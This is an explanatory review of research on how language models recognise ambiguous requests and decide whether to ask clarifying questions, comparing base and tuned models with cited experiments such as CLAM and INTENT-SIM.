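# Ambiguous and underspecified requests: what language models learn in pretraining and what must be trained

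## Ambiguous requests, possible responses and the stages of training

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Companies turn these programs into assistants such as ChatGPT, and users often leave something unclear in their requests. For example, a user who asks "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" could mean the city in New York or the one in Minnesota.

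An assistant can respond in four ways. It can ask a clarifying question to find out which reading, or possible interpretation, the user intends. In this case, it would ask whether the user means the city in New York or the one in Minnesota. It can cover both readings by listing the colleges in each city. It can guess New York and mention the guess, so that the user can correct it. Or it can list only the New York colleges. This last response is a silent commitment, meaning that it answers one reading without indicating that others exist. A user in Minnesota would spot the error quickly here, but probably not if the question had been about a state tax filing deadline.

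OpenAI (2025) uses the Rochester question as an example in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It approves the answer with a stated assumption and marks the clarifying question alone as a violation. But it considers a clarifying question right for "Who's on the roster of the giants?", which could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Tokyo. Giving the San Francisco roster without stating the assumption is a violation unless the assistant has some record that the user follows that team. Both judgments follow from a rule that the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking.

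Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used similar categories in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a study of agents that search the web and write long reports. Their labels were Ask, Assume (the agent states an assumption and continues) and Unaware. Unaware matches silent commitment, but the label implies more than the behaviour shows, because a model can never mention an ambiguity and still have some trace of it in its internal computation.

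### Kinds of unclear request

An ambiguous request has two or more distinct readings. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lists several sources of ambiguity: an unstated time ("Who was the president?"), a name shared by several people ("Who is Ben Stone?"), and a work with several versions ("Who played Annie?", which has different answers for 1982, 1999 and 2014). Such questions are common. In the paper's random sample of 1,000 items from AmbigQA, a standard set of test questions, 575 were labeled "ambiguous", and these broke down into 2,460 narrower questions, a little over four each.

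An underspecified request omits information that the assistant needs to determine which response the user wants. OpenAI's example is "Help me write a Valentines day card to my husband". The request leaves out the tone, the shared memories and any details about the husband, rather than allowing a few competing readings. In the conversations that Wen and colleagues collected, researchers tended to leave out the scope of a question, the exact technical term, or their preferences about the answer.

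*LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, distinguishes ambiguous from underspecified requests more strictly. It defines an ambiguous request as one with several valid interpretations, each with its own potentially complete answer, and an underspecified request as one that can't be solved until the missing information arrives. The Valentine's card would not count as underspecified by this definition, since a model can write a card for an unknown husband, though not a good one. The categories also overlap, as in "Who was the president?", which has many readings because it omits the year. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses "underspecified" for both missing components and double meanings. Two studies that report how often models handle "ambiguous" questions well may therefore have used different kinds of questions.

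Task ambiguity is a different problem, in which it is unclear what job the user wants done. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built a test for it in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. Suppose a user labels "The bear is in the meadow" with X and "The researcher is in the museum" with Y, then asks for a label for "The bear is in the museum". The labelled examples fit two jobs equally well: the answer is X if the job is to spot animals and Y if it is to spot outdoor places. Tamkin and colleagues contrast this with a clear job on an unclear input, such as working out whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The Rochester question is of the second kind, because the user plainly wants a list of colleges.

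### Four abilities that can come apart

Handling the Rochester question well takes several abilities, and a model may have some without the others. It must infer the likely reading, which without other clues is presumably New York, the larger city. It must also notice that another reading is possible, which it could fail to do even when its guess is right. It must then decide whether to ask, given that the user might mean Minnesota and that a mistake would do them little harm. Finally, any question it asks must be useful. "Could you tell me more?" is a clarifying question in form, but it would not help the Rochester user.

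Su and Cardie gave ten models the same questions in two settings, asking in one whether each question was ambiguous and in the other only for an answer. Models that often recognised ambiguity in the first setting seldom asked for clarification in the second. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that fine-tuning quickly taught models when to ask but improved the accuracy of their final answers much less, in part because a model could be right to ask and still ask about the wrong missing detail.

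When a model picks one reading without saying so, its answer therefore gives little evidence of why. The model may not have represented the second Rochester at all, or it may have represented it without using it in the answer. A clarifying question is also weak evidence that the model noticed the ambiguity, because a model that asks about everything will also ask about ambiguous requests. To show that a model notices ambiguity, an experiment has to include clear questions and check that the model treats them differently from ambiguous ones.

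### From predicting text to answering requests

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in the text. The resulting base model has not been specifically trained to treat a question as something to answer.

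A base model may continue a prompt instead of answering it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described the same behavior in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If a user asked the company's GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was guessing at the pattern of a random web page. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a base version of Ministral 3 3B,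 a small recent model, continuing an instruction as though it were the start of a document.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models given a bare question typically repeat it, invent further questions, add background, or answer in a disorganised way. Researchers studying ambiguity can mistake the invented questions for clarifying questions. A base model that follows the Rochester question with "Which Rochester has the best colleges?" may be continuing a page of frequently asked questions rather than asking the user anything.

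Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example requests paired with good responses, from which it picks up the question-and-answer format. In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, compare whole responses, and the training makes the higher-rated kind more probable. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO, to make responses with high predicted ratings more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons. Lambert points out that SFT works token by token from good examples only, whereas preference training scores the response as a whole and includes examples of what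 to avoid.

Many recent models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, where the model is rewarded for a correct maths answer or a program that passes its tests. A tuned model is any model that has had SFT, preference training or both, whatever other training it has had.

### How researchers get answers from a base model

Since a base model continues documents, researchers write a document whose natural continuation is an answer. The simplest method is a template with headings that mark where the question ends and the answer starts. A few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples before the real case. Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL, a fixed 671-word prompt containing a description of a helpful assistant and three carefully styled examples. OpenAI's models then graded responses to 1,000 requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The base model Llama-2-7b averaged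 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, against 4.47 for Meta's own tuned version. A stronger base model, Mistral-7b, averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its official tuned version.

So a poor result from a badly prompted base model means very little. In an extreme case, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave three base models multiple-choice questions and recorded which option number each model scored highest. The models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time in every set of questions, and the study left these results out of its analysis of preferences. A test that has a base model label questions "1" for ambiguous and "2" for clear could go wrong in the same way.

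Prompts that give the model a lot of help have the opposite problem. If the worked examples show an assistant asking about unclear requests, the habit of asking comes from the prompt, and the base model's responses can show at most that it detects when to ask.

### Does tuning add ability or only format?

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the disputed view that tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had already suggested that tuning "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues trained a base model on only 1,000 examples and obtained a strong assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training"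 and tuning teaches it which format to use. Lin and colleagues let a tuned model write its answer and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. The token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "However" and "cannot". Objections to the hypothesis came from harder tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Raghavendra and colleagues in which style stopped improving after about 100 examples while reasoning kept improving with more. Lambert also thinks the base model sets most of a final model's potential, but he calls the hypothesis wrong because he thinks extracting that potential takes far more than a thousand examples. Lin and colleagues themselves allowed that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may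 still need tuning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) holds that no amount of later training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining.

A tuned model could agree with its base model at nine token positions in ten and still give a different one of the four responses to an ambiguous request every time. Whether a response asks a clarifying question or silently commits to one interpretation depends largely on its opening words, and Lin and colleagues found that base and tuned models differ most at those early positions.

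### Latent, trained, selected or suppressed

An ability is latent in a base model if a prompt, or a measurement of the model's internal signals, can reveal it without any change to the weights. To test whether the ability to recognize ambiguity is latent, researchers can give a base model a mix of ambiguous and clear questions and see whether some prompt makes it ask for clarification more often on the ambiguous ones. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal states, and see whether it can tell the two groups apart. If the ability must instead be trained, prompts and probes should fail or do much worse than a tuned model, while training on suitable examples should succeed. One successful prompt is enough to show that an ability is latent, but failed prompts can't rule it out, because an untried prompt might work.

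Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the idea into a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ },

the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target score when it has access to the model. A low value means that the model already holds most of what the task requires. On a set of school maths problems the three base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the largest of them, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. The best scores took much more. The smaller Olmo 3 7B needed about five million bits to reach its maximum on the same problems, whereas after tuning, anything beyond ten thousand bits made little difference. (The tuning data had included training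 material for these problems, which may explain part of the drop.) Some of their programs retrain the model on a few examples, so a short program does not always show that an ability is latent in the sense above. Nobody can compute the shortest program either, only find ever shorter ones, so every measured value is an upper bound.

There are two possibilities between "latent" and "must be trained". Training may select one of the base model's existing behaviours. In that case, the base model already asks about unclear requests in some contexts, as people on forums do, and tuning makes asking the default. A good prompt should then get the base model to ask about as well as the tuned model does, and tuning should change how often the model asks more than how well. Training may instead suppress a behaviour, so that the base model points out an ambiguity that the tuned model doesn't mention. Evidence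 for this would be that the base model handles ambiguity better than the tuned model under a fair prompt, while a probe still detects the ambiguity in the tuned model.

Both patterns occur in other kinds of judgment. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their tuned versions, using probes alongside the models' own answers. The probes distinguished human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the answers did not. Tuning lowered the answers' d′, a measure of how well they distinguish two classes, by 0.34 on average. The probes were at or near perfect in every model at judging whether negated statements were true, but several base models answered badly, and tuning corrected the answers. In the two models with a public checkpoint after each training stage, the authorship answers changed during SFT, before preference training. When Laubrock added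 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts to a fine-tuning dataset, the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages.

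## What next-word prediction and preference training should each produce

Theory gives some idea of what to expect from a base model before any experiment. One argument is that a model can't predict text well without working out what the writer wants. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a detailed version of this argument, which applies to requests as follows.

1. People write for a purpose, and the purpose shapes the words they choose.
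2. They often leave the purpose unstated, but the words so far carry evidence of it.
3. A model that uses this evidence predicts the next words better than one that ignores it, so training on prediction favours models that infer the purpose.
4. A request to an assistant is also text that someone wrote for a purpose.
5. A model trained only to predict text should therefore be able to infer, at least roughly, what a user means.

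### From predicting text to inferring intent

Andreas describes writing as a process in which a person with beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, then produces words to carry it out. The training data contain only the words, but a model that predicts them well should develop internal representations that stand in for the beliefs, desires and intentions. He claims that current models sometimes do this, approximately and partially, and that the representations then influence what the models write.

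Andreas illustrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 articles without author labels. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one type, it wrote that type's statements 89% of the time. The web is much messier than this encyclopedia, and Andreas says the evidence from real models covers only narrow aspects of what an author believes or intends.

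Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a related idea a mathematical form. They wanted to explain why a model that has just read "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In their account a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, generates each training document, and the model has to infer the concept to continue the text. Its prediction is an average over the possible concepts, weighted by how likely each one is given the prompt:

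p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

(They use an integral, because there may be a continuous range of concepts.) The readings of a request can take the place of the concepts. If a base model gave the New York reading of the Rochester question a weight of 0.6, its prediction would be

p(reply) = 0.6 × p(reply | New York) + 0.4 × p(reply | Minnesota).

On this account a base model already has the weights that it would need to decide whether to ask.

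The proof assumes that the model fits its training data exactly and that a simple statistical process, a hidden Markov model, generated the documents. Real models meet neither condition. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert knowledge for statistics, cites a finding from the same year that language models also fail a test of Bayesian reasoning, which requires future predictions to equal the present one on average. That is a good reason not to treat the weights as exact probabilities, but a model could fail the test and still favour New York over Minnesota by a sensible margin.

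### Why inferring intent may not lead to a question

The argument that predicting text teaches a model to serve a user is weaker. To predict a stranger's reply to a question on a web forum, a model needs to know what the asker meant only as far as the stranger cared. The stranger might make a joke, complain about tuition fees or advertise a college, and next-word prediction trains the model to reproduce all of these in proportion to how often they occur.

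Andreas accepts much of this. He says his small network was not an author of any type, though it could act like one in the right state. His evidence from real models supports this view. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the web are wrong, GPT-3-era models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. One of the many writers a base model can imitate may be someone who interprets unclear requests helpfully. Tuning would then mostly select that writer.

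*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models and found that people did not often ask clarifying questions about ambiguous language. Most of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, for the sake of efficiency. When people did ask, they tended to act first and then check that they had done the right thing. A model that predicted such conversations perfectly would rarely ask before answering, even if it was good at inferring what people meant.

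A model can also assign weights to several readings without expressing them in its reply. If it gives New York 0.6 and Minnesota 0.4 and samples its replies accordingly, it will list New York colleges about six times in ten and Minnesota colleges the other four. Each time, it commits to one reading without saying so, and the uncertainty is visible only to someone who asks many times. This happens because each word the model generates narrows what can follow. Once it has written "University of Rochester", the rest of the list will almost certainly be about New York. It will ask a clarifying question only if one is a likely continuation.

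Varied answers can also come from missing knowledge. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, separate this from uncertainty about what the user means. A model that gives three different dates for an obscure battle may not know the date, and asking the user would not help. They also point out that many ambiguous sentences have one dominant reading. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but a system that asked which Boston was meant would waste nearly every user's time.

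### When a question is worth its cost

Long before large language models, researchers built systems that weighed probabilities and consequences to decide whether to ask the user a question. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that estimated from an email how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the consequences of each action, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) applies the same approach to spoken conversation, including an automated receptionist. The system chose what to ask by the value of information, which is how much the answer would improve its best decision on average.

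A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Suppose a request has two readings and the likelier one has probability p. An answer to the reading the user meant is worth 1, an answer to the other is worth 0, and asking costs the user c in time and effort. Assume that the user replies, that the reply settles the matter, that the model knows the right answer under both readings, and that the conversation ends once the model answers. Then:

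value of answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

value of asking = 1 − c

Answering is worth p and asking is worth 1 − c, so the model should ask when the chance of a misreading, 1 − p, exceeds the penalty for asking, c. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.2, answering is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.8, so the model should ask. With p = 0.9 and the same c, it should answer.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a game in which a model must work out which item in a shop a customer means. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, answering immediately scores 2p − 1 on average. Asking one question that settles which item the customer means, then answering correctly, scores 0.9, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.95. Even so, about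 two thirds of the training conversations drawn from real data needed no question, and a model that always asked would lose points on all of them.

Easy corrections, however, favor answering over asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks only when the net expected value of asking exceeds that of acting. Its estimate of the value of acting allows for the chance that the user will correct a mistake. When users could do so, the assistant often calculated that asking had no advantage. In the illustration, suppose a user who gets the wrong list notices and obtains the right one, but loses k in value by having to correct the mistake. Answering is then worth 1 − (1 − p)k. With k = 0.2, that is 0.92, compared with 0.8 for asking. Asking is better only if k exceeds 0.5. This may be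 why OpenAI's guidelines favor an answer with a stated assumption for the Rochester question, where the user can easily spot and correct a wrong guess.

People seem to weigh similar things when deciding whether to ask, though not very precisely. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people choose a reply to questions like "What drinks do you have?" People tended to list everything when the menu was short and the customer's taste was unknown, and asked more when the menu was long. A second experiment used requests such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets. Some uncertainty raised people's ratings for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but further uncertainty added almost nothing, and worse consequences for a mistake added only four or five points.

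Listing the whole menu is like answering both readings. If the extra length lowers the answer's value by d, the answer is worth 1 − d under either reading. With d = 0.1 it is worth 0.9, which is better than asking or guessing. This advantage disappears as the number of readings grows. If each extra reading lowers the value by another 0.1, covering four readings is worth only 0.7, and asking a question that settles the matter is better.

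### What raters reward when they see only the first reply

In standard preference training, raters compare candidates for the assistant's next reply without seeing how the conversation would continue. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, argue that this undervalues questions, because their benefit comes a turn later. In their simulated conversations about films, GPT-4's questions received no reward on the first turn. By the second turn, starting with a question had led to better recommendations than starting with a direct answer, especially when the request left out most of what the user wanted. The simulated user always answered, which real users may not do.

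The same illustration can show which responses such ratings favor. Assume that raters interpret requests as users do, so that a share p of them have the more likely reading in mind. Assume also that each rater prefers an answer that fits their own reading to a question, and a question to an answer that doesn't fit. A share p of raters then prefer the direct answer to the question, so the majority prefers it whenever p is above 0.5. But asking serves users better on average whenever p is below 0.8, so for p between 0.5 and 0.8 the majority prefers the response that is worse for users. At p = 0.6, 60% of raters choose the New York list, although its average value to users is 0.6 and the question's is 0.8.

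This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that raters give a question no credit for the later answers it makes possible. Some developers may well instruct raters to reward useful questions, which would shrink the range. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) also suspect that rating only the first reply is a problem, and in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* they tried basing the ratings on later turns instead.

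If 60% of raters prefer a direct answer, preference training can produce a model that answers directly almost every time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when ratings depend on information the reward model doesn't have, such as how a rater read the request, the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count. This is the average probability that raters prefer a reply to the alternatives. With only two candidates, it amounts to majority rule. Reinforcement learning then makes the top-ranked reply more likely.

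Questions do even worse when raters can also choose a reply that covers both readings. Suppose each rater ranks the list for their own city first, then a combined list for both cities, then the question, then the list for the wrong city. At p = 0.6, the combined list wins 67% of its comparisons, the New York list 60%, the Minnesota list 40% and the question 33%. The question ranks below even the Minnesota list, which most raters consider wrong. It can never come first, because every rater prefers the combined list to it. When p is above two thirds, the New York list comes first.

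Actual ratings partly fit this illustration. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined cases in two large datasets where raters disagreed about which reply was better, and attributed about a fifth of them to an underspecified request. One request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One reply described the database in the first person, and the other imitated its command prompt. Even when raters disagreed, reward models trained on such data favoured one reply about as strongly as when raters agreed. On a separate set of underspecified requests, an AI judge gave replies that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, and clarifying questions 6.94. The illustration predicts this order, though an AI judge may not score replies as human raters would.

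### Predictions for the experiments

If first-reply ratings do discourage clarifying questions, they do so by changing what the model writes. They don't directly reward a model for losing the distinction between ambiguous and clear requests, so the model could still represent that distinction internally. The drop in asking should also be largest where one reading is moderately more likely than the others, since when one reading dominates, answering without asking both earns good ratings and serves users.

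Selection and suppression both start from a latent ability, so in the table "latent" on its own means tuning leaves the ability roughly as it was. Asking "selectively" means asking more often about ambiguous requests than about clear ones. A drop in the rate of questions after tuning doesn't prove suppression, because the model may have stopped asking only where a question wasn't worth asking.

| Hypothesis | Well-prompted base model | Tuned model compared with its base model | Answers over repeated attempts | Probes of internal signals | Training on examples of asking |
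|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | Asks selectively | Equally selective under the same prompt | Cover several readings before and after tuning | Separate ambiguous from clear requests in both models | A few examples are enough |
| Selected | Asks about as selectively as the tuned model | Asks more often by default, but no more selectively | Cover several readings before tuning | Separate them in both models | A few examples make asking the default |
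| Suppressed | Asks more selectively than the tuned model | Asks less, even when a question is worth its cost | Cover several readings before tuning, and mostly one after | Still separate them in the tuned model | A few examples bring asking back |
| Newly trained | Does not ask selectively under any prompt tried | Much more selective | Vary before tuning, but not in line with the readings | Fail or do poorly in the base model, and work in the tuned model | Needs many examples, and keeps improving with more |

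## Prompting base models to notice ambiguity and ask

The prediction about a well-prompted base model is the easiest of these to test, because it takes only a prompt and a set of questions. In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) made an early attempt with davinci, an OpenAI base model similar to the original GPT-3, and text-davinci-002, which they describe as a GPT-3 model with an extra stage of SFT on human-written demonstrations. They used both through OpenAI's public interface and do not show that text-davinci-002 started from davinci, so differences between the two may not all come from tuning.

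### Trivia questions with a piece missing

Kuhn and colleagues took 200 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, and wrote an unclear version of each. In some they replaced a name with a pronoun, changing "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" to "Where in England was she born?" In others they made a phrase more general, changing "Europe's largest silk producer" to "Europe's largest producer". Each unclear question can be clarified with a single piece of information.

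Most of these questions are underspecified rather than ambiguous, since "she" could be almost anyone. This makes the problem easier to notice, because a reader can tell from the grammar alone that "she" has nobody to refer to, but can't tell from the wording of the Rochester question that there are two Rochesters. Kuhn and colleagues wanted a test that needed less factual knowledge than AmbigQA, whose ambiguities can be subtle.

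They also used existing datasets. ClariQ contains real search queries that people have rated for how much they need clarifying. In one part of CLAQUA, two things share a name, such as a jazz musician and a footballer both called Jack Shelton, and the prompt describes both. In the other part, the last question in a conversation could refer to either of two things mentioned earlier.

### How CLAM makes a model ask

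When the prompt simply described a conversation between a user and a question-answering bot, the models almost never asked for clarification. Kuhn and colleagues then added that the bot asks for clarification "if the user's question is ambiguous or imprecise". On the 200 pairs, this raised text-davinci-002's accuracy only from 34.25% to 37.5%, because the model still asked about few of the unclear questions. That model had SFT, so its failure can't simply be due to a base model's trouble with instructions. The methods ranked similarly with davinci, but performance was lower.

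The CLAM procedure splits the job into steps and prompts the model separately for each. To detect ambiguity, the prompt lists five trivia questions, each followed by "This question is ambiguous: True" or the same words with "False". One pair differs only in whether a woman flew solo across "this ocean" or "the Atlantic". The prompt ends with the new question and the unfinished line "This question is ambiguous:". Kuhn and colleagues score the question by the probability the model assigns to "True", rather than by the word it writes next. If the logarithm of that probability is above −0.3 (a probability of about 0.74), the procedure goes on to ask for clarification. They chose this cutoff to maximise accuracy on a separate set of questions.

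To make the model ask, the prompt gives the user's question and then starts the bot's reply with "To answer this question, I need to ask the following clarifying question:", leaving the model to finish it. Kuhn and colleagues describe the trivia version of this prompt as having no examples, but the one in their appendix contains two, with the questions "Who is he?" and "Which continent?"

A language model then replies as a simulated user. Its prompt includes the clear version of the question so that its reply fits the intended meaning. Finally, the model under test answers the original question with the whole conversation in its prompt.

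Kuhn and colleagues judged 100 clarifying questions and 100 simulated replies from each dataset by hand:

| Correct in each step | Trivia pairs | Shared names | Earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question, davinci (base) | 97% | 99% | 92% |
| Clarifying question, text-davinci-002 (SFT) | 84% | 99% | 95% |
| Simulated user's reply, davinci | 98% | 76% | 67% |
| Simulated user's reply, text-davinci-002 | 98.8% | 67.7% | 98.7% |

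The base model wrote clarifying questions about as well as the tuned model and did better on the trivia pairs. With 100 judgments per figure, the three-point gap on earlier turns could easily be chance, but the 13-point gap on trivia probably isn't. When text-davinci-002 failed on trivia, it repeated the user's question or asked something unrelated about the subject. The base model may have benefited from copying the examples closely, since the researchers made all the unclear questions with the same two kinds of edit.

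The models ranked in the opposite order at detecting ambiguity. The tuned model did well on all four datasets, and davinci distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones less reliably. Kuhn and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

The full CLAM procedure raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on the trivia pairs from 34.25% to 54.75%. Always asking did almost as well, at 53.5%, so detecting ambiguity helped mainly by avoiding needless questions. Kuhn and colleagues also computed an adjusted accuracy, which multiplies the credit for a correct answer by 0.8 if the model first asked about a clear question. This penalty lowered CLAM's score by only 0.35 points, compared with 5.25 points for always asking. Clear questions that the model asked about needlessly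 and then answered correctly therefore made up about 1.75% of all questions with CLAM and 26.25% with always asking.

Kuhn and colleagues guess, without testing it, that models seldom ask by default because their pretraining and fine-tuning data contain few conversations with clarifying questions. This fits the account in which a model asks a question only if one is a likely continuation. It may also apply to newer tuned models, which often recognise an ambiguity without asking about it.

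### INTENT-SIM: simulating the user's reply

In CLAM, the model judges directly whether a question is ambiguous. Zhang and Choi's *Clarify When Necessary* uses an indirect method called INTENT-SIM. A few-shot prompt makes the model write a clarifying question, whether or not one is needed. The model then plays the user and samples ten replies to its own question. A separate, smaller model groups replies that mean the same thing. The more evenly the replies divide into groups, the less certain the model appears to be about what the user wants.

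Zhang and Choi measure this by entropy. If a share p of the replies falls in each group, then

H = −Σ p × log₂ p.

For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. In the paper's example, 80% of simulated users meant awards won, so H = 0.72. For a request to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, 60% meant a car's trunk and 40% a suitcase or storage chest, so H = 0.97. If all ten replies agreed, H would be 0. A system that could ask about only one of these requests should ask about the trunk. The percentages are rough estimates of the weights that a model gives to different readings in the theory above.

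Sampling simulated user replies instead of final answers should keep gaps in the model's knowledge from looking like ambiguity, because a model that can't correctly answer a clear question can still simulate users who agree on what it means.

Zhang and Choi used INTENT-SIM to rank requests by how much clarification would help, and compared it with simpler methods on question answering, translation and language inference (judging from a context whether a claim is true, false or inconclusive). INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC in four of the six combinations of model and task, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant in three of those. But its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, which is not far above chance. In its best case, with GPT-3 on question answering, asking about 30% of the questions gave 49% of the improvement from asking about all of them. Sampling final answers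 and measuring how much they varied did equally well when asking about the same share of questions.

Zhang and Choi also tried a prompt closer to CLAM's, in which worked examples show the assistant deciding whether it needs a follow-up question. It decides yes in half of them and no in the other half. They used the probability of "No" as the score, and its AUROC ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. CLAM's classifier did much better on its own data, but the two had different targets. Zhang and Choi's score has to predict whether clarification will improve the answer, and a user's reply won't help a model that doesn't know the facts. Their question-answering data also came from AmbigQA, where the ambiguity is rarely apparent from the wording.

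Zhang and Choi ran all of these experiments on when to ask with the LLaMA-2 chat models and a model they call only GPT-3, without a version. They did not include a base LLaMA-2 model, so it is unknown whether tuning makes INTENT-SIM work better or worse.

### How much a clarifying answer helps base and chat models

Zhang and Choi compared base and chat versions of LLaMA-2, Meta's 2023 model family, on a later step: using the user's clarification. The chat versions had both SFT and preference training. GPT-3.5 was given all the readings and wrote both the clarifying questions and the users' answers, so the result doesn't depend on whether the tested model can ask. Each test prompt included four worked examples. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the prompt contained a clarifying exchange. "Equal" counts every reading equally, and "likely" uses the reading that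 the original annotators had in mind.

| Model | Question answering, equal | Question answering, likely | Language inference, equal | Language inference, likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | +12.8 | +14.0 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
| 7B chat | +13.9 | +10.6 | +14.3 | +9.0 |
| 13B base | +16.4 | +14.6 | +4.0 | +5.7 |
| 13B chat | +15.6 | +10.9 | +21.1 | +11.8 |

In question answering, the base and chat models gained similar amounts from clarification, with the base models gaining slightly more on the likely readings. After a clarifying exchange, the 13B base model answered 53.7% of those questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for its chat version. A base model can evidently use a clarification supplied in the prompt. Clarification made all four models worse at translating English to French, which Zhang and Choi attribute to LLaMA-2's weakness in languages other than English.

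The chat models gained much more in language inference, but it's unclear what tuning changed. Zhang and Choi also tested the models on texts rewritten to have only one meaning, with no conversation. With the readings counted equally, the 13B chat model scored 26.6% on these, compared with 28.0% on the originals and 49.1% after a clarifying exchange. If the larger gain came purely from knowing the right reading, the rewritten texts should have helped too. They may not have helped because, as Zhang and Choi point out, the rewriting changed as few words as possible and often sounded unnatural. Chat training may also have made the models better at using information that arrives in a conversation.

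The paper's 2023 version interpreted these results as showing no consistent improvement from chat training in the ability to use clarifications. The 2025 version noted the larger gains in language inference, but still concluded that chat training may not teach this kind of dialogue well enough.

### What a successful prompt proves

A successful prompt is evidence of a latent ability only if the model and not the prompt does the work. In CLAM they share it:

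| Step | Supplied by the researchers | Supplied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Labelled examples and the word "ambiguous" | A probability for "True" |
| Deciding to ask | A cutoff and a rule to ask above it | Nothing |
| Asking | A reply that already announces a question | The question itself |
| Answering | A user who always replies | The final answer |

The strongest evidence is that base models can write a clarifying question. Davinci identified the missing information in at least 92% of cases, which a generic opening could not do for it. There is no evidence that base models can decide when to ask, because the procedure made that decision. Few-shot prompts whose examples contain clarifying questions don't provide that evidence either, and some prompts make tuned models ask far too often.

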